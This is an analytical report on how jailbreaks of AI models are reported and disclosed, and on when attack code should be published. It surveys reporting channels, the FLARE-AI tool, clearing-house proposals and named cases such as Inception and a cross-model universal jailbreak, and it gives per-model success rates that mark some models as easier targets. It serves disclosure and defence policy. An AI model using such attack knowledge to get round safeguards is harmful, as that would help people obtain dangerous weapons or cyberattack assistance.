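Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change the reporting system, and Mindgard benefits from publicity about unsafe models, so none of them is neutral. They may also be more likely to publicise reports that went badly. But people who weren't campaigning about disclosure have had similar experiences. Shen and colleagues had heard back from only one of four developers when they submitted their paper, and Google did not reply to Rivasseau's report of a cipher jailbreak.

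The paid programmes are narrow. Rivasseau's jailbreak worked on models from three companies, but its printed example was about explosives, so it would have fallen outside both biology bounties and Anthropic's later cyber programme.

The developers' own accounts are more positive, but they mostly concern reports from governments and large partners. OpenAI describes weekly meetings with the UK's AI Security Institute and several fixes that followed. Anthropic says that it "moved quickly" on the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5, even though it considered the risk minor. These accounts show that developers can act on a detailed report, but not how they treat an email from someone they don't know. xAI doesn't seem to have published any account of how it handles jailbreak reports.

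Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A developer that records a report and does nothing gives future victims evidence that it knew about the danger. Their explanation is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic can be sued in the same courts and still pay people to send them dangerous jailbreaks. A small or badly organised safety team would explain an automated reply just as well.

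### How software developers and researchers share flaws

The proposals for reform mostly borrow from coordinated disclosure in software. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, either to the company that makes the software or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has operated at Carnegie Mellon University since 1988. If the flaw affects several companies, the coordinator contacts them all and helps arrange fixes. Everyone keeps the details private for an agreed period, and CERT/CC then publishes an advisory, so no company can suppress the information indefinitely.

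*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure greatly sped up the release of software patches. Governments have also written disclosure into law and regulation. For example, US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

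Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that AI models fit this system poorly, partly because there is no clear line between a vulnerable model and a fixed one. A researcher who agrees to publish "after the fix" could therefore end up disputing with the developer whether the model is fixed. They could avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand on what attack success rate counts as fixed and on a private set of new prompts for the retest. For an open-weight model, delaying publication will not protect the copies already in use.

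Jailbreaks can be reported to CERT/CC, which has already handled some, including the two in its numbered entry of April 2025. But it can coordinate only if people send it reports and developers respond.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool meant to supply those reports. To design it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five problems.

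| Problem | Example from the survey | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories clash | Some systems take only incidents, others only vulnerabilities | Accepts any flaw and sorts it with a few questions |
| Forms ask for very different information | Total fields range from 7 to 53 | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
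| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers tell competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Forms give little guidance on illegal material | Only one had guidance on child sexual abuse imagery | Stops the report and explains which authorities to contact |

Eight of the 12 reporting systems have a process for coordinating with other organisations, and nine have a way to make reports public. These totals are less encouraging for jailbreaks, because many of the forms are for conventional security flaws. OpenAI's general form for harmful content has neither feature and doesn't allow anonymous reports. None of the 12 belongs to Meta or xAI.

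To report a jailbreak through FLARE-AI, a person first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. The person then names the affected models, describes the jailbreak and explains how to reproduce it. FLARE-AI turns this into a report that both people and software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named. If the person selects Anthropic, OpenAI and CERT/CC, the tool sends the report to all three, converting it to each recipient's format where necessary. The person can also download the report without sending it.

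FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so it doesn't build up a central collection of working jailbreaks that could be stolen. It also can't make recipients act on the reports. It sends some of them to developers' existing email addresses, and a company that sends researchers an automated reply could do the same to FLARE-AI. The main gain would then be that CERT/CC and other developers also had the report.

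Several organisations helped design the tool and have committed to connecting their systems to it. The experts included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI. Mark Jaycox co-wrote both *FLARE-AI* and Google's explanation for excluding jailbreaks.

The tool became public in July 2026, and on 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it as still early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. No figures seem to have been published since then on how many people have used it or how developers have responded. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports about real flaws they had found earlier, but left the tool's effect on reporting and repair to future research.

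### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to create an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak against a public standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. The developers would have a limited time to fix it. Afterwards, the clearing house would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took.

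0DIN's *Program Scope* covers many companies' models and offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails, a small fraction of what Anthropic or OpenAI may pay for a universal jailbreak of their biological safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though outsiders can't see how much they share.

Unlike FLARE-AI, the clearing house would have to hold dangerous jailbreaks while developers worked on them, so it would need excellent security. It would also depend on the companies for money and cooperation. A developer that ignores emailed reports today has little reason to join a scheme that would publish how long it takes to fix jailbreaks, unless a government or its customers insist. Even a modest version would help with the companies that do join, because someone who finds a jailbreak would no longer have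 to persuade each of them separately.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading rubrics, keep reporting channels open all year, narrow their NDAs and share data on jailbreaks and defences. Any company could do most of this alone. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a step towards a public rubric for cyber jailbreaks.

### The figures nobody publishes

None of the five developers appears to publish how many jailbreak reports it receives, what share it confirms or fixes, how long the fixes take, or how often a fixed jailbreak works again on a later model.

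Developers could publish figures on how they handle jailbreak reports, because some already do so for other flaws. Brown and Jaycox reported that Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the bounty programme's first year, and that about one in six led a product team to make a change. That is similar to the rate in Google's wider bounty programme, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks, which were outside the programme's scope. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI usually assesses a security report in about a day and resolves it in about three weeks, but xAI gives no such figures for jailbreaks.

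A single repair rate could also mislead. Suppose two companies each receive 100 reports. One confirms 20 jailbreaks and fixes 18, so it can advertise that it fixes 90% of confirmed jailbreaks. The other confirms 60 and fixes 36, twice as many, but its rate is only 60%. An average repair time can mislead too if it leaves out jailbreaks that the company never fixed. A fair comparison would require the number of reports received, the number rejected, the age of those still open, and retests with new wordings.

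## Should attack code be published before there is a fix?

Code for a jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks should usually not be published before there is a fix. Early release can reduce misuse if the developer would otherwise leave the weakness unfixed for a very long time. But a researcher can often apply much the same pressure by reporting the weakness privately and setting a deadline.

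### What release is supposed to achieve

One argument for release is that other people can check the result. Chao and colleagues built their public archive partly because so many authors had withheld their prompts. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026), a post about a universal jailbreak, describes tests on 23 models from seven companies but leaves out the prompt. Removing one part of the prompt cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but the author identifies this part only as "component-1", so other researchers can't test why it matters. The author offers a private report to AI companies and government institutes, who could check the figures, but most academics couldn't.

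A second argument for early publication is that publicity makes developers act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose open release before a fix, acknowledge that some researchers publish flaws to force a quick repair, while others want attention or revenge. Disclosure seems to speed up patches in conventional software, but the record for jailbreaks is less encouraging. In 2025, Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University had found that a jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery.

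A more recent case is Inception, one of the two jailbreaks in the numbered entry that CERT/CC published on 25 April 2025. CERT/CC had notified most of the affected companies 50 days earlier, but X only 17 days earlier. According to the entry, various companies had changed their services, but its only company statement is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak.

According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, a security researcher retried a jailbreak called Inception on Claude a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The researcher says that exactly the same prompts still worked, although Anthropic had marked the report "resolved". If this is the same jailbreak, it still worked almost 19 months after CERT/CC's entry. Nobody seems to have confirmed the researcher's claim. CERT/CC described the method without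 printing the prompts, so Anthropic was under less pressure to fix it than if the full attack had been published.

Developers can come under great pressure without any public release. Anthropic says the June 2026 order against Fable 5 resulted from a report by Amazon researchers that had reached the government. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* instead attributes the order to the publicity around Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak claim that week. Anthropic is more likely to know because it was dealing with the government directly, though it also had reasons to play down Pliny's claim.

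Jiang and colleagues gave a third reason for releasing the code for their ASCII-art attack: to help others test models. Developers need examples of attacks, and Peng and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn a lot from just one, but a private example works as well as a public one. The argument is stronger for people whom nobody thinks to contact, such as small companies and academics who work on defences, because they may never see a jailbreak unless somebody publishes it.

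Finally, users and policymakers need to know which models are unsafe. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* was written to raise awareness, but expresses concern that naming vulnerable models would also direct attackers to them. Naming them seems worth the risk, because a company choosing a model can use a published success rate directly, while an attacker still has to find a jailbreak that works.

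### What can go wrong

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, criminals can use it to collect dangerous information before the developer responds. Some people would try to exploit such a jailbreak. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

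A defender of release could reply that such people already have jailbreaks. 0DIN says it held 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended the model, and expected to find more once access returned. It had 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN's business depends on finding jailbreaks, so it has an interest in showing that they are common. Even if its counts are right, a jailbreak in a security company's private catalogue doesn't help a criminal who has never seen it, and release matters most to people who couldn't have found one themselves.

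Publishing attack code for one model can also expose other companies' models. The two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's entry worked on seven or eight companies' services with almost identical wording. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak that took two to three hours to get working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time. If one developer had fixed it overnight, an attacker could still have used it on another developer's model. But this is also an argument against telling only one developer, since the others would remain exposed without knowing it.

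Open-weight models stay exposed permanently. The same jailbreak succeeded on about 100% of requests with every DeepSeek model in the test and with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. With reasoning off, it succeeded on 99.4% of requests with Kimi K2.5 and about 20% with its successor, Kimi K3. It never succeeded on K3 with reasoning on, but anyone can keep using K2.5.

The usual reply is that open-weight models are easy to misuse anyway. Davies reports that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models, and Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests in their tests. Another jailbreak is of little use to someone who can retrain a model to remove its refusals, but it may greatly help someone who can only paste text into a website that hosts the model, unless the host adds a filter.

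### When would release reduce misuse?

Suppose people misuse a jailbreak at a steady rate while few know about it, and public release multiplies that rate by r. If the developer would take P days to fix it after a private report and Q days after a public release, total misuse before the fix is proportional to P in the first case and to r × Q in the second. In this simple model, release reduces misuse only if Q is less than P/r, which means the fix must come more than r times as fast.

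All the numbers here are illustrative. At r = 10, if a private report would lead to a fix in 100 days, the developer would have to fix a published jailbreak in under 10 days. It might block the published wording that quickly, but stopping the method would probably take longer. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this limit.

| Assumption | Release reduces misuse only if the fix then takes less than |
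|---|---|
| r = 10, private fix in 100 days | 10 days |
| r = 2 instead | 50 days |
| r = 100 instead | 1 day |
| Attackers find and spread the jailbreak on day 50 | 55 days |
| Attackers find and spread it on day 20 | 82 days |
| Private fix takes 1,000 days | 100 days |

Independent rediscovery matters a lot because secrecy then protects people for only part of the time. If attackers start sharing the jailbreak on day 50, a private report leads to 50 days of misuse at the low rate and 50 days at ten times that rate. This equals 55 days at the high rate, so the limit rises to 55 days.

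People do rediscover jailbreaks. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* presents a jailbreak built on the same idea as one that Pliny developed separately, and Pliny's worked on GPT-5.2. The paper's author later found that other people had already published every technique in the prompt. In the model, however, a rediscovered jailbreak is assumed to spread as widely as a published one. If one criminal finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, misuse may rise only a little, and the limit stays closer to 10 days.

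A private report may also never lead to a fix. If the developer ignores it, misuse continues at the low rate for as long as the model is available. Suppose release would get the jailbreak fixed in 30 days. At r = 10, those 30 days would cause as much misuse as 300 days of secrecy, so release would be better only if the developer would otherwise have left the jailbreak working for more than 300 days. Many models don't stay on sale for much longer than that. And if the developer ignores the public release too, misuse stays ten times as high. The researcher's account of Inception, if it is accurate, may be an example of a developer that made no lasting fix after either a private report or publication.

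Release compares less favorably with private reporting when several companies share the weakness. Suppose four companies have equal misuse, and each would take 100 days to fix the jailbreak after a private report. If the jailbreak becomes public, three fix it in five days, but the fourth still takes 100. Release then causes nearly three times as much total misuse, because misuse at the fourth company continues at the higher, post-release rate for all 100 days. Release would still cause more misuse even if the other three fixed the jailbreak instantly.

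The weakest part of the model is r, which nobody appears to have measured. It might be close to 1 for a small variation on a well-known trick, and far higher for a program that lets an unskilled person attack any AI model. It probably changes over time, as news of the jailbreak spreads and people lose interest.

The model also gives every case of misuse equal weight. A single successful biological attack would outweigh any number of fraudulent emails, so researchers should be much more cautious about publishing jailbreaks that work for biology. The model counts misuse only until the developer makes a fix. If the fix blocks only the published wording, people can reword the prompt, and misuse may stay well above its level before publication.

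### Describing the method without the prompt

A researcher can explain in general terms how a jailbreak works without publishing the prompt. In its proposed severity scale, CNAS treats an openly published prompt as more widely available than an openly published technique. Withholding the prompt stops people who would only have copied it.

Withholding attack code does much less to stop skilled attackers than unskilled ones. Timm and colleagues built their attacks mostly from published ideas, not published prompts, so the method may be more valuable than the prompts to someone who can write their own. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* raises the concern that even a general description might let somebody rebuild the attack. It was published anyway, partly because every component was already public.

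A general method can help attackers more than any single prompt. CNAS says the automated search method that the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026 started "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". The paper presumably helped defenders too, but the example shows that leaving out prompts doesn't make a publication harmless.

Researchers can also release a jailbreak without meaning to. The jailbreak in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* started as a prompt for generating examples of misbehaving AI agents, which the author needed to train safety monitors. Turning it into an attack took an afternoon. The author now advises researchers who build such tools to ask, before publishing them, how few changes would turn them into a jailbreak.

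### Publishing after a deadline

Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour a limited embargo, during which the researcher can still warn other affected companies privately. A deadline puts pressure on the developer before attackers have the jailbreak.

The illustrative model can show when setting a deadline is better than immediate release. If r is still 10 and publication always leads to a fix 20 days later, immediate release causes as much misuse as 200 days of secrecy. If the researcher sets a 90-day deadline and the developer just meets it, the total is equivalent to 90 days of secrecy. If the developer does nothing until publication, it is equivalent to 290 days. The deadline therefore leads to less misuse on average if the developer has more than a 45% chance of meeting it. For a 30-day deadline, the chance only has to exceed 15%, but a shorter deadline is harder to meet.

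So a researcher can reasonably wait a month for a developer to fix an attack before publishing the code, even if a fix seems unlikely. If the company has ignored several earlier reports, though, the chance of a fix may be below 15%.

A long delay before publication doesn't guarantee that every developer fixes the problem. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak that was first reported in September 2025, at least ten months before the paper was published. By then the jailbreak no longer worked on the newer Claude models in the test, and Grok models resisted it much better than they had the previous autumn. xAI may have fixed it deliberately, but the author couldn't confirm that. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still very vulnerable and answered 26 of 29 harmful cyber requests with reasoning off, so withholding the prompt was still worthwhile.

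Embargoes also depend on developers having people to handle the reports, so a deadline is least useful with a developer that has nobody reading them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support public programmes for reporting ways round safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They hope these programmes will encourage responsible disclosure, but warn that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer needs good basic security first. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, explores how far methods from software security can help.

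### FAR.AI's two versions

FAR.AI used a mixture of these approaches for its July 2026 tests. Timm and colleagues gave leading AI companies an unredacted report before publication, so that the companies could correct errors and improve their safeguards. They also sent the affected companies full transcripts of harmful answers. The public version has the overall results and general descriptions of the techniques, but leaves out details that would help someone repeat the attacks. Some charts identify techniques only by number.

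Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version if they give their name, organisation and intended use. This lets some outsiders check the work, which they couldn't do if only the developers had it. But FAR.AI decides who counts as established, and hobbyists, who have found many of the best-known jailbreaks, might not qualify. Each extra copy also makes a leak more likely.

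FAR.AI didn't require a fix before publishing. Its last round of tests was in the week of 13 July, so the makers of the newest models had at most about three weeks' notice. That would be short notice for releasing working code, but it is easier to defend for a redacted report, especially since the attacks came mostly from public ideas and customers had good reason to want the results. An attacker who reads the public version learns that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the easier targets, but still has to build the attacks.

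### Sharing among developers and governments

Developers could also share jailbreaks with each other without publishing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to exchange both jailbreaks and defences routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. The clearing house they propose could host examples of jailbreaks for companies to train classifiers on. This would address the problem of transfer, because a report to one company would protect the customers of the others.

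Sharing attacks privately under an agreement between developers would do little for companies outside it, and the public could not tell which members had ignored a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to reveal how much they use their existing sharing agreement.

CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on models across the industry and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. A government could test more models than most researchers can, and could press companies that ignore emailed reports.

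Giving officials control over publication is more troubling. An agency might want to keep a jailbreak secret to use it against foreign targets, or to avoid embarrassing a company it relies on. CNAS doesn't explain what would happen to a researcher who published without permission. Independent researchers would have more reason to cooperate if they could publish the general findings after a set deadline, even without permission.

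### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld it. No developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed the claim, and there is no public evidence that it led to a fix.

Pliny's record makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. The earlier jailbreak of GPT-5.2 used an idea that another researcher independently found to work on many models. But SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed in June to have "liberated" Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed that claim after examining the examples. Outsiders at least had screenshots to debate in that case. When a jailbreak is withheld, they can't tell whether it would meet any definition of universal.

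If the prompt worked, withholding it was responsible because attackers couldn't copy it. But unless Pliny also sent it to the developer, the developer couldn't use it to fix the weakness. The announcement may also have encouraged other people to look for the same weakness.

Pliny could have had the claim checked without publishing the prompt. A body such as CERT/CC or the UK's AI Security Institute could run the jailbreak on harmful requests that Pliny hadn't seen, then publish the model version, the date and the success rate. It could send the prompt to every affected developer at the same time and repeat the test after each one reported a fix.
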